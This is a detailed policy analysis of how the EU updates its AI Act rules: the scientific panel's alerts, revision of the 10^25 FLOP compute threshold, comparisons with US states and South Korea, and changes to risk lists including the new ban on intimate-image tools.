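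The selection rules called for one to three nationals of each EU country on the panel, if suitable experts applied, and required at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The European Commission's list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU countries. Eleven of the 60 members come from outside the EU and those three countries, one fewer than the maximum. One of them is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who leads the International AI Safety Report and can bring its findings directly to the panel.

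Candidates for the panel had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas listed in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Several areas match familiar risks, such as cyber offence, and one covers the measurement of training compute. Another covers "emergent systemic risks", including models that deceive people, copy themselves or come into conflict with other AI systems. The Commission therefore sought people who could recognise dangers outside the code's four specified risks.

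The panel had met at least three times by the end of November. Besides an earlier regular meeting, it held a special one on 9 October about loss of control, after which it contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the meeting of 23 November, the first that members attended in person. They discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

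- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Neither that account nor the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions a qualified alert. This is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't sent one, because alerts may not have to be published. The implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but it doesn't mention alerts. The call for experts lists "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts" separately, which suggests that the duty to publish doesn't cover alerts. The panel could have sent an alert in September, and the AI Office could have closed it two weeks later, without either being made public.

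Outsiders also know little about how the panel would vote. The secretariat must publish the rules of procedure, but the Commission's page did not mention them in November. The panel may not have adopted any by then.

### Independence, time and access

Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, called the panel one of Europe's most influential digital governance bodies in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), seven months before it had any members. Its independence rules give good reason to think it could become one. Members serve in a personal capacity, and during their term they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of interests covering the past five years. Because the employment ban applies only during their term, former employees of AI companies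 can join, which brings in people who know how developers work but raises some doubt about their loyalties.

The panel also adds a great deal of expertise to a small office. The AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people in September 2026, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The panel has about 50% more members, and some have spent years studying risks that public officials are only now beginning to assess.

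Panel members do this work part-time. Most have academic jobs, and the regulation requires only "the necessary effort" on the tasks they take on. National market surveillance authorities can also ask for their help. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but not for alerts that members start themselves. A thorough alert could take weeks of unpaid testing and writing.

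The panel also depends on the Commission for its organisation. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the Chair from the members, after hearing the panel's recommendation, and decides whether to renew members' two-year terms. These arrangements do not let the Commission veto alerts, and there is no evidence that it has tried to prevent one. Its control over renewals could still discourage members who hope for another term from criticising the AI Office too openly.

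Working closely with the AI Office also has advantages for the panel. At the November meeting, officials briefed the panel on their first enforcement actions, which outside experts would normally learn about much later. The AI Office passed the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic through its own requests. The panel's advice can therefore have an effect without an alert, which may be unnecessary when the two bodies agree.

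An alert is most valuable when the panel and the AI Office disagree, because it forces the AI Office to make a decision it might otherwise avoid. But this is also when the panel is weakest, because its members would be unpaid, they would need the AI Office's approval to see a provider's documents, and the AI Office could close the alert without explaining why. Paying members for work on alerts they start themselves would be a cheap improvement, perhaps once 20 members had supported the proposed alert. Publishing the number of alerts received and closed each year would let outsiders see whether the AI Office was ignoring the panel, without revealing trade secrets.

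Experts who know one another's work may also overlook the same things. The University of Cambridge reported that three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had joined the panel, including the panel's Chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Together they make up one in twelve of the panel's members. This overlap is hardly surprising in a small field, and the nationality rules bring in people from many other places. Still, a majority of 31 is less reassuring if many of the experts learned about AI risk from the same colleagues and papers.

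### Why an alert does not add a risk category

Under Article 90, an alert from the panel concerns a particular model, which is narrower than the "emerging risks" the European Commission said the panel would alert the AI Office to when it invited experts to apply. Even a successful alert affects only that model and its provider, and leaves the code's four specified risks, the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII unchanged.

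Repeated alerts could still help to establish a new category. Suppose that in one year the panel sent alerts about the models behind four companion chatbots, each with evidence that the model had encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. The AI Office could investigate each model separately, but together the alerts would also show that the problem extended beyond one company's product, and they would give the people updating the code facts and dates to use. If only one alert won majority support on the panel, or if the AI Office kept all four confidential, nobody outside would see the pattern.

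For a new category, an opinion would probably work better than an alert. The panel can use an opinion to discuss a type of risk without accusing a particular provider, and the secretariat normally has to publish it. The panel's initial work areas mostly follow the code's existing list, with "socio-technical risks" the main addition. But in November the AI Office invited members to suggest topics for future work, and a member who thinks the list is missing something could start by suggesting it.

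## Moving a compute threshold: delegated acts, decrees and annual reviews

Changing the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP affects every provider at once, whereas a qualified alert can bring one model into the EU's stricter class. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief governments on an update, but by early December 2026 the threshold had not changed.

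### The Commission's duty to keep the threshold current

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's consolidated text gives two examples of relevant developments. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computation lets companies well behind the leaders afford 10^25 FLOP. The Act leaves the Commission to decide which reason matters more.

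A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The stricter class is defined by these capabilities, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could also belong in it, and its provider would then have to notify the Commission. Without an official benchmark, a provider below the threshold would find it hard to judge whether its model qualifies and would have little reason to try. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to add benchmarks and indicators, and the Commission has said in a Q&A that it could also introduce additional thresholds.

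A duty with no deadline is hard to enforce. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals. The breach was clear because the EU's biocides law had set a deadline of 13 December 2013. The compute threshold has no such deadline, so a government that sued over it would first have to convince the court that an amendment had become necessary, and that depends on what the threshold is for.

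The Commission may also, but need not, amend Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models. These include a model's number of users, its access to tools and its results in capability tests. Article 52(4) permits "specifying and updating" the criteria. The Commission could clearly use this power to say how many users count as a large number. It is less certain that it could add a new criterion, such as a record of evading human control.

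Neither article sets a date for a review. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) says that it must review the list of high-risk uses every year, but about the threshold it says only that it can adapt it.

### How a delegated act takes effect

Article 97 sets out the same procedure for amending the threshold and Annex XIII. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state, who advise but cannot block a draft. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. This preparatory stage has no time limit.

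Once the Commission adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and the act can take effect sooner if both announce early that they won't object. Either can block the act on its own, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority, but neither can amend it. If they wanted a threshold of 5 × 10^25 and the Commission had chosen 10^26, they could only accept the higher figure or reject the act.

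If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 15 December 2026, it would normally take effect in mid-March 2027, or in mid-June if Parliament or the Council asked for more time. Some EU laws allow a quicker procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the three-month objection period for the AI Act but set a period of only two months, extendable by two, for similar acts on machinery.

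Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power. Revocation leaves existing acts in force, so a threshold the Commission had already raised would stay where it was. Otherwise the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the first five years end. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before they end, by about the start of November 2028.

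The 2026 amendments left the steps for changing the threshold and Annex XIII as they were. Legislators added two unrelated powers to Article 97, with a five-year term from 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI* shows the old and new wording of the article side by side.

### Expert advice to move to 10^26

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts on the rules for general-purpose models. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised on the 10^25 compute threshold. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and they say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

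More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let more capable models fall below a fixed figure. Several other considerations favor raising it. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to five-fold a year, which makes 10^25 FLOP less exceptional, and regulators have the staff to evaluate only a limited number of models. An older model also becomes less dangerous if defenders use newer AI to repair the weaknesses it could have exploited. Erben and colleagues would also consider the threshold too low if evaluations kept finding little risk in the models above it.

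How to weigh these forces depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to catch frontier models has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to catch every model with a given level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If both thresholds started at 10^25 FLOP and the compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, then after two years the frontier threshold would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The ability threshold would be about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, after three halvings. The two would differ by a factor of about 160, so a single number could not serve both purposes.

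The Act supports both purposes. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk, which suggests a fixed level of ability. But the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models, and Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art. The articles outrank the recital, so the reading tied to the most advanced models has the stronger legal basis.

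Erben and colleagues also favour the frontier reading. They think a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would rely on other legal tools when abilities that once required frontier-scale training spread to models trained with less compute, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

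They support this with a forecast of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The estimates range from 25 to 2,007, partly because they combine the three dates. With the 36 staff that Stan reported, the EU's evaluation unit would have more than one person per model at the low end, but each person would have about 56 models to evaluate at the high end.

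The lower part of the range looks more realistic. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. A few dozen models would still be more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind, but the regulator would not face thousands. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the stricter class. A complete list would let outsiders check the forecast.

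### How quickly a new threshold goes out of date

If the largest training runs grow by a factor *g* each year, the number of years they take to grow tenfold is:

t = ln(10) / ln(g)

If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows tenfold in 2.303 / 1.504, or about 1.5 years. After that time, a threshold of 10^26 would be as far behind the frontier as 10^25 was when the Commission replaced it.

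| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in three months | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 20 months | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 4.5-fold | 18 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 5-fold | 17 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

The objection period alone therefore takes up between a sixth and a third of the time gained by raising the threshold tenfold. Preparation adds to the delay. If the Commission spent nine months consulting and drafting, and Parliament then extended the objection period to six months, the largest training runs would have grown about 6.6-fold from the start of the work to the day the new threshold applied.

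The advice to raise the threshold to 10^26 is becoming outdated, as the expert pool finished its work in June 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing 4.5-fold a year since then, they were about 9.5 times as big by December 2026. To keep the gap that Erben and colleagues recommended between the threshold and the largest runs, the threshold would now have to be almost 10^27.

That conclusion holds only if the trend has continued. Developers may have shifted more of their computing power to letting models reason for longer when they answer, which does not count as training. The largest training runs would then have grown more slowly, and a threshold based on the old trend could be too high to cover most of the models it should. The Commission would need recent figures from providers before choosing a number.

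### Three ways to adjust the threshold, and how companies could exploit them

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. The threshold would then keep up with growth in training without anyone having to decide when to change it. But Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could influence the figure by choosing what to disclose. Suppose the largest known run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 3 × 10^25. If a company announces a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, which may exempt some of the company's own smaller models from the stricter rules. If it keeps the run secret, its smaller rivals stay under those rules. The link would also do nothing about models that become more capable without using more compute.

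Regular reviews are more predictable. Officials consult companies and technical experts at fixed intervals and look at the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in ability and improvements in algorithms. But companies can exploit the timetable. A developer that expected the threshold to rise in July might delay a training run until August or, shortly before the review, publish evidence for a higher threshold. Officials might also take months to respond to a breakthrough that came just after a review.

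Continuous assessment by a permanent body avoids that wait. Its staff would follow developments all year, build expertise and propose a change whenever the evidence supported one. Companies would have less certainty about the rules, and they could still affect the timing of changes by revealing a capability they had no plans to release. This approach also takes more staff than an occasional review.

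Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their summary, but in their fourth chapter they lean towards continuous assessment, because periodic reviews may miss important trends. The two can be combined if a permanent team watches the evidence and the Commission decides at fixed times, with an emergency procedure for breakthroughs. In the summary, they also say that regular reviews should include continuous assessment by expert bodies.

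Article 97 makes either approach difficult. If the Commission changed the threshold twice a year and Parliament or the Council extended every objection period to six months, each new figure would take effect just as the Commission adopted the next one. A single delegated act with a schedule of future increases might avoid this, though Parliament and the Council could object to approving figures so far ahead, and the schedule would be wrong if growth slowed. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding projections of the threshold instead. Companies could then plan a training run, which usually takes two to six months, with some idea of the rules that would apply at the end of it.

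Any approach the Commission chose would depend on honest figures from providers. The two common methods of estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and how long it ran and the other on the model's size and training data, can give results that differ by a factor of two. A provider that reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP with one method might therefore get 1.2 × 10^25 with the other. Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

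### The dispute over the threshold since July 2025

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, that the Commission would brief member states on its plan for updating the threshold at the AI Board meeting of 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

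Handling the compute threshold separately from the Digital Omnibus may have delayed any change to it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed the final text on 8 July 2026. Legislators changed dozens of the AI Act's provisions in that time but left the 10^25 figure and Annex XIII as they were.

Meanwhile, the Commission had been deciding which delegated and implementing acts to work on in 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had made a review of the compute threshold a priority, but ranked it below an implementing act on enforcement procedures. The criteria for systemic risk were among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised", although LexisNexis could not tell whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

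The threshold is a priority for review, but a review may leave it unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had asked for an update. By then, the threshold reflected technology that was two and a half years old.

When enforcement began on 2 August 2026, providers just above the compute threshold gained a strong financial interest in whether it moved. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

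The Commission's website still showed the 10^25 threshold in late November 2026, more than 16 months after the first report of a planned update. Even if the Commission adopted a new figure in December, the normal objection period would bring the total to almost 20 months, longer than training runs take to grow tenfold. The legal procedure would have added three to six months, so most of the delay came from the Commission's own preparation.

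### The arguments for and against a higher threshold

A higher threshold would let a small regulator concentrate on the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. It would also spare companies that train large but unremarkable models from risk assessments meant for leading developers. Erben and colleagues worry that a low threshold could burden smaller developers, and research institutions that put their models to practical use. The French and German governments have an interest in protecting their companies, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. Evaluating an outdated model takes staff time that the AI Office could spend on a newer one.

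The best argument against a higher threshold is that some of the most capable models are already below the present one. Erben and colleagues give a simple formula for estimating the computation, *C*, that a language model uses in training:

C = 6 × N × D

Here *N* is the number of parameters active at each step and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives about 6% more. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3's base model scored higher than Llama 3.1's on most of the benchmarks the company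 ran.

At 10^25 FLOP, the stricter class includes the Llama model but not DeepSeek's, and at 10^26 it would include neither. To include DeepSeek's model by compute alone, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10^24, which would also bring in many older and weaker models. The example therefore weakens the case for any compute threshold.

Computation at the time of use creates a similar problem. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better when they spend longer on an answer, but the threshold counts only computation for training. A developer could stay below it and make up some of the difference by letting the model reason for longer. Erben and colleagues accept that ability is now less closely linked to computation in the main phase of training. They saw no sign in 2025 that developers could keep making large gains by giving old models extra training that used little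 computation, but thought compute thresholds would stop working if developers could do so.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) goes further and questions whether a model needs a large amount of training compute to be risky. It points to small specialised models and to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It recommends that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds altogether. Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, and both have a commercial interest in the outcome, although the paper's views are the authors' own. The examples of distillation and DeepSeek suggest that the paper is right that compute is a weak measure of risk. Still, regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists, which they cannot do with test results or user numbers.

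Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model individually. The law does allow this, but relying on it shifts work from companies to the regulator, because providers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, while the Commission usually has to find dangerous models below it. Raising the threshold therefore makes the EU more dependent on designation.

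Raising the threshold would therefore be safer if the Commission improved the criteria in Annex XIII at the same time. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, offers a way to do this based on reach, which it defines as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Some risks, such as those from biased answers, depend more on how many people use a model than on whether it is at the technological frontier. Under the study's proposal, providers above a certain size would report how many users they have, including those who reach the model through other companies' software, and a high enough number would prompt the Commission to consider placing the model in the stricter class.

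A reach criterion could cover a popular AI companion that runs on a model well below 10^25 FLOP. It would be much less useful for a model that a handful of criminals could use to attack hospitals, where test results matter more. The Commission needs both kinds of evidence if it is to rely less on compute. In its February 2026 priorities, however, it planned to review the threshold while postponing the criteria for covering models that a higher threshold would exclude.

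### Thresholds in California, New York and South Korea

California, New York and South Korea have compute thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in force or about to apply. A model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore below their thresholds but in the EU's stricter class. This strengthens the argument for raising the EU threshold, although the other three jurisdictions could equally have set theirs too high. The three also have different procedures for changing their thresholds.

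| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Who can change it | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | A duty to amend "when necessary" |
| California | 10^26 FLOP, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Legislature and governor | Annual recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 10^26 FLOP | Legislature and governor | Annual reports from a new state office |
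| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | President and cabinet, by decree | The government's own initiative |

California's Senate Bill 53 has the clearest timetable. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider international standards and federal rules, and hear from companies, academics and open-source developers. It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. Definitions based on training compute meet all three criteria well, which may make the department reluctant to switch to a better but more complicated measure of risk.

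The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass as a bill and the governor would have to sign. California's legislature normally finishes its yearly session in September, and most new laws take effect on the following 1 January. A recommendation from January 2027 would therefore probably not change the threshold until January 2028, by which time training runs could have grown another 4.5-fold. Legislators can make an urgent bill take effect at once with a two-thirds majority. The annual deadline requires the department to review the threshold, which the EU's procedure doesn't guarantee, but it doesn't speed up the legislation needed to change it.

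California's revenue test also addresses the French and German concern more directly than a higher compute threshold would. A small company that trains a very large model still has some duties under Senate Bill 53, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The EU could not easily copy this by delegated act, because Article 51(3) covers thresholds and benchmarks for a model's capabilities, and a provider's revenue is little indication of what its model can do.

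New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report every year. As in California, a report cannot by itself change the figure in the statute. The bill that the legislature originally passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of computation. That rule addressed one known way around the main threshold without changing the threshold itself. The EU could consider something similar, since the Commission has said that additional thresholds are possible.

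South Korea can change its threshold fastest. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires safety measures for systems above a certain amount of training compute but leaves the amount to a presidential decree. To change it, the science ministry drafts an amendment, normally publishes it for at least 40 days of comment and sends it to the cabinet for approval, without a vote in the legislature. The government published the original draft decree on 12 November 2025, and it took effect with the Act ten weeks later. If the compute used in training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by only about a third in ten weeks.

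Besides meeting the compute threshold, a system covered by the Korean decree must use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. These extra conditions should mean that fewer large but harmless systems are covered. But they also leave more room for argument about who is covered, because a company can calculate its training compute much more easily than it can decide whether a risk is "serious".

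A decree also gives the legislature less chance to stop a bad change. A Korean government that wanted to help a national AI company could raise the threshold in a few months, whereas Parliament or the Council could block the European Commission from doing the same. This makes the EU's objection period useful, and three months is short compared with the time the Commission has already spent. Requiring the Commission, by a fixed date each year, to either amend the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it would speed up the slowest part of the EU procedure without weakening that check.

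## Adding a risk to the EU's lists: the code of practice, high-risk uses and prohibitions

Besides the compute threshold that determines which models face stricter rules, the EU keeps three lists that determine which harms its rules cover. The code of practice names the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models must assess. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and Article 5 lists practices that the Act bans. Only the list of bans had changed by early December 2026, although it is legally the hardest to change.

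| List | Who can change it | Regular review | Changes by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | The AI Office organises the drafting, the Commission assesses the result, and each provider decides whether to sign | "As appropriate" | None since publication |
| Annex III | The Commission, by delegated act, within eight fixed areas | Every year | None |
| Article 5 | Parliament and the Council, by new legislation | Every year | A ban on tools that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |

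### Four compulsory risks and a search for others

The code's safety and security chapter defines its four compulsory risks fairly broadly. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear category covers models that make an attack much easier for people with few skills, or that make an attack much more damaging. Cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

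Some dangers that have no entry of their own still come under one of the four. The code mentions models that create or improve other AI models as a possible source of loss of control, so a provider should consider automated AI research under that heading. The code's first draft, from November 2024, had six compulsory risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination as separate entries. By the third draft, in March 2025, neither was on the compulsory list.

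Providers must also look for other systemic risks, in three steps. A provider first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An appendix suggests examples, including harm to public mental health, damage to democratic processes, and non-consensual intimate images. The provider must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, as well as information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

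Next, the provider examines each risk's characteristics. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products other companies build on the model. Harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse is more likely to qualify. Finally, the provider decides which risks are systemic and assesses those in the same way as the compulsory four. It describes the process in a report to the AI Office.

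The second step leaves a lot of room for judgement, so a provider could follow the code without making users any safer. For example, it might list emotional dependence on its chatbot as a risk to public mental health, then reject it because smaller and older models also make engaging companions, which means the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

No signatory appears to have publicly declared a fifth systemic risk under the code. The nearest example is automated AI research, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic list separately in their own policies, but the code already treats it as a possible source of loss of control. Providers may have named further risks in their confidential reports to the AI Office, so they could have identified more than the public record shows.

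### Updating the code

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge, but sets no interval. The scientific panel could recommend a fifth risk in an opinion, and governments or companies could ask for one, but none of them can force the AI Office to start a review.

The first version of the code took more than nine months to produce, and it is the only guide to how long an update might take. The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts chaired the working groups and produced three drafts before the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, over two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. An update that adds only one risk should be quicker, but the drafters would still have to define the risk precisely enough for providers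 to test for it.

Once a code is ready, the Commission assesses whether it covers the Act's duties for general-purpose models, taking account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, which would have made it generally valid across the EU. The Commission had shown little interest in doing so, and LexisNexis listed codes of practice among the items for secondary legislation that the Commission had de-prioritised in February.

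The European Parliament and Council then removed this option in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law. They reasoned that such codes have limited legal effect and don't need formal approval. This makes future updates slightly easier because national governments no longer have to vote on an implementing act, but the Commission can no longer make the code generally valid for companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta.

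Signatories have considerable influence over updates, because a provider that objected to a fifth risk could reject the new version and demonstrate compliance with the Act in another way. The AI Office therefore has a reason to propose only additions that most large developers will accept.

How signatories apply the code can also change while its wording stays the same. They meet to talk about this in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, and in March 2026 they discussed harmful manipulation. On this risk, the code refers to "large populations" without giving a number, and it doesn't prescribe a particular test.

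Suppose the Taskforce's members agreed to test how their models behave in long conversations with lonely or distressed users. Providers could begin within weeks, and part of the problem with AI companions would be covered by an existing risk. But a company could drop an informal practice just as quickly, and one that hasn't signed the code wouldn't take part. The Taskforce would also have much more trouble with a danger unlike any of the four existing risks, because it would have no definition to interpret.

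### The criteria for high-risk uses

Annex III is about what people use AI systems for, whatever model a system runs on. Providers of the listed systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight, among other duties. The uses fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential public and private services
- law enforcement
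- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act, with the same objection period as for a new compute threshold. The use must be in one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider how widely people use the system, what data it processes, what harm it has caused or could cause, whether that harm is reversible, and how far people depend on the system's results. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

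These criteria work best for uses similar to those already listed. For example, Annex III covers AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, so the Commission could compare AI that prices car insurance directly with that entry. A new kind of product may have no suitable comparison and may fall outside the eight existing areas, and the Commission cannot add a ninth by delegated act. Under Article 112(2), in RGPD's *Article 112*, it only has to report on the need for new areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

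The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a use that the Commission added to the list today would bring no new duties for about a year. This makes changing the list somewhat less urgent, though companies designing products now would benefit from knowing what it will contain.

### The first yearly review

Article 112 requires the Commission to assess every year whether Annex III and the list of bans need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. This duty is firmer than the one to update the compute threshold "when necessary", but the Commission still missed the first deadline, in August 2025. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the review would be ready in April. The review appeared on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

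The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) used three kinds of evidence, including the views of national governments and a public consultation. The Commission asked the governments in May and June 2025, and most of those that answered saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices or the list of high-risk uses. The public consultation that summer drew 547 replies. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list or questioned whether it needed new areas. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the current list, which makes support look stronger than the answers justify.

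The third source was the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Officials reviewed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and found that almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws. They examined about 30% of the incidents in detail. Around two-thirds of these related to existing or possible bans, and the rest to the areas in Annex III.

The Commission excluded hypothetical incidents that had not yet caused harm. This makes sense for a ban, which needs strong justification, but the Commission is then likely to find a new risk only after someone has been hurt. The data were nearly a year old when the report came out, and a yearly review that takes another year to publish can miss two generations of AI models.

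In its review, the Commission proposed no change to Annex III and wanted more evidence before making any. It marked many uses for further monitoring, including AI companions, debt collection, tenant screening and political disinformation. One government had asked whether therapy chatbots should count as high-risk, and the Commission replied that most of them would not fit any listed use. It added that the most harmful ones might already fall under the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, and that users must at least be told they are talking to a machine.

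The main reason the Commission gave for waiting was lack of experience, since authorities had not yet enforced the bans and the high-risk rules did not yet apply. That was reasonable in 2025, but the Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so the reviews due in 2026 and 2027 will also come too early to draw on experience of enforcing them. If the Commission keeps waiting for such experience, it may not change Annex III before 2028 unless a scandal changes its mind.

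The second review was due in 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. In its first report, the Commission identified one "potential regulatory gap" in the list of bans, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but legislators had agreed to close that gap 13 days earlier.

### How the EU banned AI tools for intimate images

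The Commission cannot change Article 5 by delegated act. In its review, it would consider proposing a new ban only if a practice not already listed there undermined EU values or fundamental rights and other EU laws left a gap.

AI tools that undress people in photographs met both conditions long before the EU banned them. In June 2019 the news site Vice reported on DeepNude, an app that turned ordinary pictures of women into fake nudes. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had circulated such images of them. Several respondents raised the problem in the Commission's consultation, which closed on 18 July 2025. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Omnibus without a ban on these tools.

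A much larger scandal followed around the turn of the year, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Act already bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerability, but the European Commission concluded that these bans did not cover such tools, because the tools don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. It said the same in a letter to the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky, which Bertuzzi reported on in March 2026. By then, members of Parliament and national governments were pushing to add a ban to the Omnibus.

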